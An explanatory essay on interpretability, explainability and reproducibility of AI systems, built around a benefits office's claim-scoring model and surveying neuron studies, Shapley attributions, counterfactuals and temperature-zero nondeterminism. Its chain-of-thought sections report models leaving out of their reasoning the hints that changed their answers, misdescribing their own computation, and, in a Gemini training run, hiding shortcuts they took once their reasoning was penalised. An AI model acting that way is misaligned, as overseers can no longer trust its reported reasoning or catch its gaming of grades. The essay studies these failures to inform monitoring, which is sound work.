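In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped discover the circuit that researchers first cited as evidence of superposition. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles", and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. In 2023 an OpenAI project that he had started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

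Cammarata attributes much of the apparent muddle in what neurons respond to to how they develop in training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its triggers had nothing in common. He says the cat and car neuron responded to a V shape that both have.

He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. The two percentages measure different things. Researchers could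 know what nearly every part of a model is for and still be unable to explain why it failed.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide independent evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study published that November. They examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes the word "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

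Despite this finding, a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions, and facts are still hard to locate. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts.

### What would count as success

Suppose a researcher says that forty neurons in the office's new network detect gaps in a claimant's address history. She should then be able to predict which unseen claims will activate them. Switching the neurons off should change the scores of those claims and leave most other scores unchanged. She should also be able to state how much of the network's flagging the neurons do not account for.

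*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), another Goodfire paper, runs similar tests. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model, and another AI model used these to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activity with activity simulated from the descriptions. This recovered 73 per cent of the performance that such a replacement could restore. Finally, they used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

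The first two tests resemble Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded evaluation, with an AI model in place of the human. They are good evidence that the descriptions are informative, but no evidence that a person who read them would understand the network. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really have several unrelated meanings.

Describing neurons one at a time does not show how many a researcher must follow at once. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in their model's specialised sub-networks, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.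 Larger models may therefore be harder to follow as a whole, even if their individual parts are clearer.

Two leading teams have scaled back their aim of understanding models completely. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic towards research that should help safety work within 18 months. Such research would succeed by, for example, catching misbehaviour that other methods miss.

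By that standard, the results for neurons are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do and help auditors find hidden behaviours. A developer who only wants to block harmful text may therefore do better with a trained classifier, even though nobody fully understands how it works.

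### Krishnan's objection

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), doubts that the concept deserves so much attention. She argues that it has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can establish that a technical property such as having few inputs captures it. People also tend to want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as avoiding discrimination, which they may be able to achieve in other ways. For example, the benefits office could review a random sample of all claims and compare the model's error rates across groups of claimants, without understanding any of the model's weights.

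Lipton had already accepted that "interpretability" was ill-defined, and asked anyone who calls a model interpretable to state which property they mean. Some of those properties are precise enough to measure. For example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured simulatability as the gap between a participant's guess and the model's prediction. Krishnan's criticism still applies to developers who call a model interpretable because it is small, without testing whether anyone understands it.

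Doshi-Velez and Kim partly agree with her about whether interpretability is needed. They argue that a machine that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation, because its mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that it works. Interpretability matters when nobody can fully specify in advance what the system should do or how it might fail.

Lipton describes one such case, in which a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk. That was accurate for past patients, because hospitals had treated people with asthma more aggressively. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, yet using the model to decide who needed urgent care could have deprived those patients of that treatment. A doctor who can read the model's weight for asthma can spot the problem. Krishnan could reply that an audit of the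 predictions might also reveal it, but the auditor would have to think to check patients with asthma.

Checking outputs may also become less reliable as language models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor such a model by reading its outputs could miss more of what led to its actions, which strengthens the case for inspecting its internal activity.

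## Explainability: answering why an output was produced

When a benefits office's model flags a claim, the claimant usually wants to know why, rather than how the whole model works. Explainability requires an answer that is both correct and usable. A list of the model's ten million weights would be correct, but the claimant couldn't use it. Telling them "we check some claims at random" would be false, even though they would understand it easily.

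### Why this and not that

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications to find out how people explain things to one another. He concluded that why-questions are usually contrastive, meaning that someone who asks why P happened wants to know why P happened instead of Q. Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. People often leave the foil unspoken, but whether an explanation works depends on it. For example, "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either choice.

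The claimant with the score of 0.6 has two missing documents, two address changes and an earlier overpayment, and could have several foils in mind. Suppose a neighbour has the same address changes and an earlier overpayment but no missing documents, and so scores −1.0. If the claimant asks why the office flagged their claim and not the neighbour's, the answer is the missing documents. Suppose instead that the claimant's file was the same last year, except that the overpayment had not happened yet, and so scored −0.6. The answer to "why this year and not last year?" is then the overpayment. The claimant can understand both answers without knowing the rest of the formula, because each answer leaves out whatever the two cases share. Miller notes that the hard part is working out the foil when a person asks only "why?"

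People also tend to pick out one or two causes, and they find causes more satisfying than statistics. Hearing that the model estimated the probability of a fault at 0.65 would not help the claimant much.

Miller distinguishes explanation from justification and causal attribution. A justification gives reasons a decision is good, for example that checks protect public money, and may leave out how the decision came about. Causal attribution identifies and displays the causes, but the person still has to work out an explanation from them.

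Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, make explainability depend even more on the audience. They define it as a process that produces understanding in a particular group of people, who interpret what they learn about a model in light of what they already know. By this definition, publishing the formula makes the system transparent but explains it only to claimants who come to understand it. Sokol and Flach also want people to be able to question and contest an explanation, as they would in conversation.

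### One output or the whole model

A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general. Models designed so that people can follow them, such as the benefits formula, are their own global explanations. To explain a large network globally, developers might average the size of each input's effect over many claims, or fit a simpler model that imitates the network.

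Such averages can mislead people about their own case. Suppose one claim in ten involves an earlier overpayment. Relative to the average claim's score, an earlier overpayment adds 1.2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.08 to a claim's score, and not having one subtracts 0.12. The average size of the effect is about 0.22, but no claim's score changes by that amount.

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) sorts explanations by the question they answer. Attributive explanations tell a person what led the system to its output. Contrastive explanations answer "why not something else?" and "what if the information were different?" Actionable explanations show how to change the *system* so that the same information leads to a better outcome. These help the analyst, but the claimant cannot change the formula and needs to know what they could change about the claim.

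### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the output. The best-known method uses a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint profit among partners who contribute different amounts. The inputs take the place of the partners, and the profit is the gap between the score being explained and the average score in a comparison group. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built this method into the widely used SHAP software in 2017.

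To calculate the shares, the office starts from the comparison group's average score. It then sets the inputs to the claimant's values one at a time and records how far the average moves at each step. An input's effect can depend on the order. If a model adds one point only when a claim has both a missing document and an earlier overpayment, and the claimant's claim has both while the comparison group's claims have neither, whichever of the two inputs the office sets last appears to add the whole point. Shapley's rule averages each input's effect over all possible orders, so each of the two inputs gets half a point.

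For an input i, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that does not contain i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the average score after the office gives the inputs in S the claimant's values and fills in the others from claims in the comparison group. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is what input i adds when the inputs in S already have the claimant's values, and the fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The shares always add up to the whole gap.

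In the benefits formula, each input adds the same amount whatever the others are. The order therefore makes no difference, and the calculation shrinks to:

share = weight × (claimant's value − group average)

| Input | Claimant's value | Average of all claims | Share | Average of flagged claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing documents | 2 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 2.4 | −0.32 |
| Address changes | 2 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
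| Prior overpayment | 1 | 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| Total | | | 3.08 | | 0.20 |

The claimant's score of 0.6 is 3.08 above the average claim's −2.48, and missing documents account for the largest part of that gap. The average *flagged* claim scores 0.40. Address changes contribute most to the gap between the claimant's score and that average, while missing documents contribute negatively because the claimant is missing fewer documents than most flagged claimants.

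The model, the claim and the method are the same, but the main reason has changed because the comparison group, which acts as the foil, is different. A claimant who asks "why me?" probably wants the comparison with all claims, while a caseworker deciding which flagged claim to open first may care more about what distinguishes it from the other flagged claims. An attribution is therefore incomplete unless it names its comparison group. An office could draw attention away from an input by choosing a group in which the claimant's value for it looks ordinary.

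The calculation gets harder as the number of inputs grows. Three inputs form 8 sets, but 30 form more than a billion, so the software usually takes shortcuts or approximates. Filling in inputs from other people's claims can also create impossible cases, such as a 25-year-old who has drawn a pension for twenty years. The model's scores for these cases reveal little about real claimants but still count toward the average. A share describes only the model's behaviour, so the 0.80 for address changes does not mean that moving house causes faulty claims. Even developers misread attribution plots.

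### What would have had to be different

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people such explanations of automated decisions in 2017, partly because an organisation can do so without revealing its model. The usual method is to search for the smallest change that is enough:

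minimise distance(x, x′) subject to z(x′) ≤ 0

Here x is the actual claim and x′ is an altered version that the office would not flag.

| Change to the claim | New score | Does the office still flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| One fewer missing document | −0.2 | No |
| One fewer address change | 0.1 | Yes |
| Two fewer address changes | −0.4 | No |
| No earlier overpayment | −0.6 | No |

Three of these changes would have prevented the flag, so the office has to choose which to mention. The office cannot make that choice by mathematics alone, because someone has to decide whether one document is a "smaller" change than one overpayment. The document is the most useful answer for most claimants, since they can send it in but cannot undo a move. The overpayment would matter more to someone who believes the office recorded it by mistake.

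A claimant who treated Shapley shares as advice could be misled here. Among flagged claims, address changes have the largest share, but one fewer address change would not have removed the flag. One fewer missing document would have removed it, even though missing documents have a negative share.

Counterfactuals hold only until the office retrains the formula, and they leave out most of the reasoning. Someone who hears only about the missing document never learns that the office counts address changes, and so cannot object to it.

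### Faithfulness and plausibility

A convincing explanation of a large network's output may be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model did, while plausibility is how convincing a person finds it. Asking users to rate explanations measures only plausibility. Miller points out that if the aim is to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation might work better, which would benefit the office but harm the claimant.

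Post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the fact, are especially prone to this problem. Sokol and Flach warn that methods designed to work with any model may misrepresent a particular one. Developers must choose and tune several components of each method, and different choices can produce different explanations.

The basic test of an explanation's faithfulness is to change the inputs it cites and see how the output changes. If an explanation lists missing documents as the main reason for a flag, changing that input should move the score more than changing the inputs ranked lower. A tester also has to look for influential inputs that the explanation leaves out.

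### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) examَines how often explanation methods conflict. Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists what they regarded as disagreement, then compared six post hoc methods on four datasets. The methods often differed on which inputs mattered most, how to rank them, and whether an input pushed the output up or down. Practitioners tended to settle such conflicts with improvised rules of thumb.

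Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Some methods report how fast the output changes as each input changes. For the benefits formula, they return the weights, which puts prior overpayment first at 1.2. Shapley shares computed against all claims put missing documents first. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. With a neural network, the rankings could also differ because of approximation errors, and a person who sees only the rankings cannot tell which is the cause.

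In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau and colleagues later proved that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, a family of methods that includes SHAP can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour. They recommended deciding on the question first and then answering it directly by running the model many times on altered inputs.

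*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) similarly judges explanations of a language model's behaviour by whether they help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. An AI agent searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour, then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt, to isolate the cause. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function when explaining a piece of code. It claimed that the inputs 10 and 2 produce numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The code called these inputs "max" and "min", and the names misled the model. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

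Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools, including sparse autoencoders, that read a model's internal activity. They gave another AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions for either of the two models studied. Similar tools had helped auditors in earlier research, but those researchers had deliberately trained a hidden behaviour into the model.

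The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but almost never the link between them. One tool's descriptions stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that made a difference. The agent could not alter the model's internal activity, so methods that do so might have performed better.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

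Language models can also produce explanations themselves. Many now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the benefits office used such a model, the model might write that two documents are missing and the office has overpaid this person before, so a caseworker should look at the claim. This is close to what the claimant wanted, and unlike a post hoc explanation, it comes before the output and can influence it. But the text may omit something that influenced the output, or cite something that did not.

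*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists what written reasoning needs to be faithful. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must really depend on the steps, and the text must include every critical cause, but not every calculation. Sound reasoning is a less strict requirement, because a model can reason badly, and a faithful account would then include the mistakes.

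A model's written reasoning can fail to explain its answer, and some of these failures do more harm than others. If a prompt contains a suggested answer, the model may work backwards from it and write a derivation that appears to lead there, which gives the reader a false reason. A model may also write that the long side of a triangle is 16 cm, then use the correct 13 cm in the next step without comment. The final answer is then right but doesn't follow from the written steps.

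In a third case, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, added 36 and 59 partly with internal features that worked like a look-up table. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues class this explanation as incomplete rather than false, which seems lenient.

Many researchers rely on written reasoning anyway as an account of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues estimated that 21.7 per cent of 1,000 papers on the subject from April 2024 to June 2025 did so. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did. These figures are estimates because a language model, GPT-4o, classified the papers from excerpts.

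### How often the reasoning omits the cause

Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably made the difference, and faithful reasoning should mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

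Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models with open weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. An AI judge scored whether the reasoning in these cases acknowledged the hint, and the rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge the hint more often. Young also scored the same cases by searching for key words and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of AI judges.

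| Hint | Acknowledged, AI judge | Acknowledged, key words first |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took the answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
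| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two procedures disagree most in the cases involving the professor. The keyword search accepts any mention of the professor's view, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A model that wrote "the professor says C, but let me work it out" and then argued its way to C would pass the keyword search, even though it would mislead the reader about why it chose C. Studies of faithfulness thus have a disagreement problem similar to the one Krishna and colleagues described.

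DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent with Young's judge, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, changes to the model and a looser standard may all have contributed. It is safer to compare models within one study than across studies, and no single percentage describes how faithful a model is.

Many users see only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the outcome. The reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not in 55.4 per cent of cases, both mentioned it in 32.4 per cent, and neither did in 11.8 per cent. Someone who read only the answer would therefore have learned about the hint in about a third of cases. A benefits claimant who sees only the model's reply could easily have a worse explanation than a developer who can read its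 reasoning.

Planted hints are artificial, and Zaman and Srivastava, cited by Barez and colleagues, caution that tests that use them can overstate the problem. But Karvonen and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning in response to prompts without planted hints.

### When training penalises the reasoning

Developers may be tempted to penalise a model's reasoning when it reveals cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that did this by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a good grade without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent, but the share of the shortcuts taken that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

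*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common during the run. If those features track the real number of shortcuts, shortcuts that the model did not mention in its reasoning became about four times as frequent. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving.

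This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

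Barez and colleagues still consider written reasoning useful for communication and monitoring, provided that anyone who presents it as an explanation also reports a test of its faithfulness. Written reasoning may be more trustworthy on hard problems, because when a model needs to write out its steps, its answer is more likely to depend on them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning and observes whether they affect what follows. It links harder tasks to a larger causal role for the reasoning.

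Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. The written steps would then cover only part of the computation behind an answer, even if every one of them were faithful.

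## Reproducibility: getting the same result again

Even a faithful explanation of an output applies only to the run that produced that output. If the benefits office scored the same claim again tomorrow, or retrained its model, both the answer and its explanation might change. Anyone who calls a system reproducible has to state the conditions, because a system may give the same output every time on one computer and a different output on another.

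### Reproducibility and replicability

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent computational results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that ask the same question but collect their own data. An auditor who runs the benefits office's code on the office's old claims is testing reproducibility. If another city trains a formula on its own claims and also finds that missing documents predict faults, it has replicated the finding.

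The National Academies expect reproduced results to match almost to the last binary digit in many cases. Replication is a matter of degree. A failed replication may reveal a mistake or an unknown effect.

Until recently, computer scientists used "replicated" and "reproduced" the other way round. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, awards badges to papers whose results another team has confirmed. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) preserves the old rules, under which "replicated" meant that the other team had used some of the original code or data, and "reproduced" meant that it had used none. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced a swap of the two definitions to match other fields. In a computing paper from 2018, "replicated" may therefore mean what "reproduced" means now. ACM's archived page is confusing because its terminology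 section puts the old headings above the new definitions.

Other writers define reproducibility in terms of replication. In *Exploration of core concepts required for mid- and domain-level ontology development*, Horsch, Chiacchiera and colleagues describe it as the capacity to replicate results consistently under identical conditions.

### Same output, same analysis, same conclusion

After surveying the competing definitions, Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, does not distinguish reproducibility from replicability. He calls an experiment reproducible if an independent team, working from the original team's documentation, can reach the same conclusions. If the original team repeats its own experiment, he calls that repeatability. He sees little value in someone else running the same code on the same hardware, since only the person running it has changed.

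His definition allows three degrees of agreement. Suppose the benefits office reports that its formula caught 70 per cent of the faulty claims in a test, and concludes that the formula works better than checking claims at random. An outside analyst then repeats the study.

| Degree | What has to match | What the analyst might find |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The outputs themselves | The model flags exactly the same claims |
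| Analysis | The conclusion, using the same analysis | Some flags differ, but the model still catches far more faulty claims than random checks do |
| Interpretation | Only the conclusion | Measured by money recovered instead, the model still beats random checks |

Outsiders can check the outcome only if the original team published its outputs. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2022) cites an earlier analysis that found just 4 per cent of AI studies published them.

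Gundersen separately classifies reproductions by the material they use. In type R1 the investigators have only a written description, in R2 they also have the code, in R3 the description and the data, and in R4 all three. More material makes reproduction easier, but a success then shows less. An R4 success may show only that this code gives this result on these data, while an R1 success shows that the conclusion survives new code and new data. These labels could be confused with those of an older scheme, described in *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023), which runs the opposite way, with R1 for the fullest documentation.

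### Why the same experiment gives different results

Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley list 41 choices that can change the result of a machine learning experiment or the conclusion that researchers draw from it. They cite Pham and colleagues, who trained a deep learning model 16 times with the same set-up and got accuracies from 9 to 99 per cent. Pham and colleagues also surveyed about 900 people, and 84 per cent did not know or were not sure that the way researchers implement an experiment causes such variation.

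Much of the variation is deliberate. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. A computer generates these random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so a different seed can lead to a different network. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable if nothing else changes, but the repeated result may still be unusually good because of that seed. Gundersen and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how much performance varies over several runs.

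Chance also affects results when developers split their data into a training set and a test set. If the benefits formula catches 70 of the 100 faulty claims in one test set, it could easily catch 65 or 75 in another. Scores for programs that analyse the grammar of sentences differed by 2 to 12 per cent between the standard test set and randomly chosen ones. Yet only 30 per cent of the AI papers in one sample specified their test set.

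Hardware matters because computers round numbers, and different processors round or order their calculations differently. One team found that its program always gave the same result on one graphics processor (GPU) and always gave a different result on another. Software has similar effects. In one case, a software library's documentation misdescribed how the library set a network's starting weights, and the results were not reproducible in PyTorch, another library. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that changing the version of PyTorch altered the results. For one task, labelling the parts of an image, the researchers could not make training fully repeatable even with every seed fixed, so they ran it 200 times to measure the remaining variation.

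Leakage can produce a result that anyone can reproduce but that is still wrong. It occurs when a model is trained on information that it should not have until the test, or would not have in real use. Suppose the office's records include whether it sent the claimant a repayment letter. The office sends these letters only after a review finds a fault, so a model trained on this input would do very well on old claims but be useless on new ones. An auditor who ran the same code on the same data would get the same high score.

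Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) gathers reviews from many fields that found leakage or related errors in published work. The errors affected 48 of the 71 papers in a review of clinical epidemiology, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry and 11 of 58 in software engineering. The shares vary partly because the reviewers looked for different faults, but they show that rerunning a study does not replace checking its design.

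Researchers who study a hosted model, which runs on its owner's computers, also cannot keep a copy of it. The owner can change the model without changing its name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had dropped from 84 to 51 per cent. Owners also withdraw models. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it was ending access to Codex, which many published studies had used, although it then made an exception for researchers. Naming the exact version helps only while the company still offers it. Researchers can keep a model with downloadable weights for as long as they like.

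### Why a language model varies at temperature zero

Even a fixed language model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the text should never vary, but in practice it often does. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why.

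Because computers round, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 would leave the total at 1,000. But adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but also add far more numbers. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals, all close to the exact answer of zero.

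When a language model generates text, its calculations normally don't depend on which of the GPU's parallel cores finishes first. On one GPU, the same multiplication repeated 1,000 times gave exactly the same answer. The order in which cores finish can change from run to run, but it is largely not the cause of different results, though many engineers thought it was.

The same prompt can produce different text because the load on the server varies. To save time, a server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many requests have come in. With a large batch, each core can work through whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum into pieces, share them among the cores and then combine the partial totals. This changes the order in which the numbers are added, and therefore the rounding. The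 effect is usually too small to notice, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one is ranked higher, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

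The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, the part of the model that looks back over earlier text might have to combine 1,000 items. In ordinary software, the number of pieces they are split into depends on the load. The corrected software always uses pieces of 256, with one piece of 232 left over. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 responses from 26 seconds to 42.

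LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the approach. Anyone who accepts slower service can therefore get repeatable output, though changing the GPU or software version can still alter it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the GPUs also affect responses. The problem is worse in models that reason at length, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning and the final answer.

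If the benefits office used a hosted language model, the model could flag a borderline claim when the service was busy but not when it was quiet, even though nothing in the claimant's file had changed.

### How consistent the answers are

Users often don't need identical text. If a model says Feynman was born in Queens on one run and in New York City on another, both answers are right, because Queens is part of New York City. A researcher may care only whether the overall finding holds. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models on questions about Scrum, a method of managing software projects, and ran each combination of model and prompt five times. The scores for a given combination varied by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, and the models' ranking did not change. In Gundersen's terms, the study is analysis reproducible, at least when the same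 team repeats it.

The average score can stay the same between runs even when individual answers change. Two runs might both score 90 per cent but get different questions wrong. This wouldn't affect the ranking, but it would matter a great deal to someone who asked one of those questions.

Consistency also depends on what people ask. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) put the same 44 questions about a research paper to a DeepSeek model eight times, then measured how similar the answers were on a scale where identical texts score 1. Answers to factual questions, such as the publication reference, averaged 0.92. Answers about which data the researchers had used averaged 0.75, and justifications averaged 0.55. Differences in wording can also lower the score, so the low figure does not prove that the justifications contradicted one another. But an office that asks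 a language model why it flagged a claim should ask several times before passing the answer on.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly. When a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every run, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. All five solved every family when one success in four tries was enough.

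Some of this drop follows from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time and errs at random would get all four variants right in about 89 per cent of families (0.97⁴). If it had to answer each variant correctly twice, the figure would fall to 78 per cent. The best models did better than that over more runs, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

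Kelly and colleagues chose their starting questions partly because at least one of five earlier models had got them wrong, so the results overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general. The weaker models did far worse than the best. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family in at least one of four tries and solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. For an office that handles thousands of claims without supervision, the score for solving a family every time is more informative than the single-try score that most benchmarks report.

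### Trying to reproduce published AI research

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 needed data or hardware that the team could not get. The team spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 and did not contact the papers' authors, on the principle that the documentation should be enough.

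| What the original team shared | Papers tried | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 22 | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Half of the papers that the team tried were at least partly reproducible. The rate was 86 per cent where both code and data were available and 33 per cent where only data were. The label "fully reproduced" is generous, because the team finished every experiment for only three papers, none of which had shared code. The five successes in the top row are therefore based on the experiments that the team had time to complete.

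Papers with poorly documented or incomplete code still tended to be reproducible, perhaps because even partial code clarifies details that the text leaves unclear. Problems with data were more serious. The team failed to reproduce any of the five papers whose online dataset did not match the one in the paper, or any of the four that did not explain how the researchers had split their data. It also failed with both papers whose code was available only in a compiled form that nobody could read.

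Seven papers are too few to give a precise rate. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 49 to 97 per cent for papers with code and data, and from 15 to 58 per cent for papers with data alone. The intervals overlap, and teams that share their code may also do more careful work. Heavily cited papers are probably easier to reproduce than most, but a team with more time or specialist knowledge might have succeeded more often. Edward Raff tried to reimplement the methods of 255 machine learning papers without using the original code, and succeeded with about 63 per cent.

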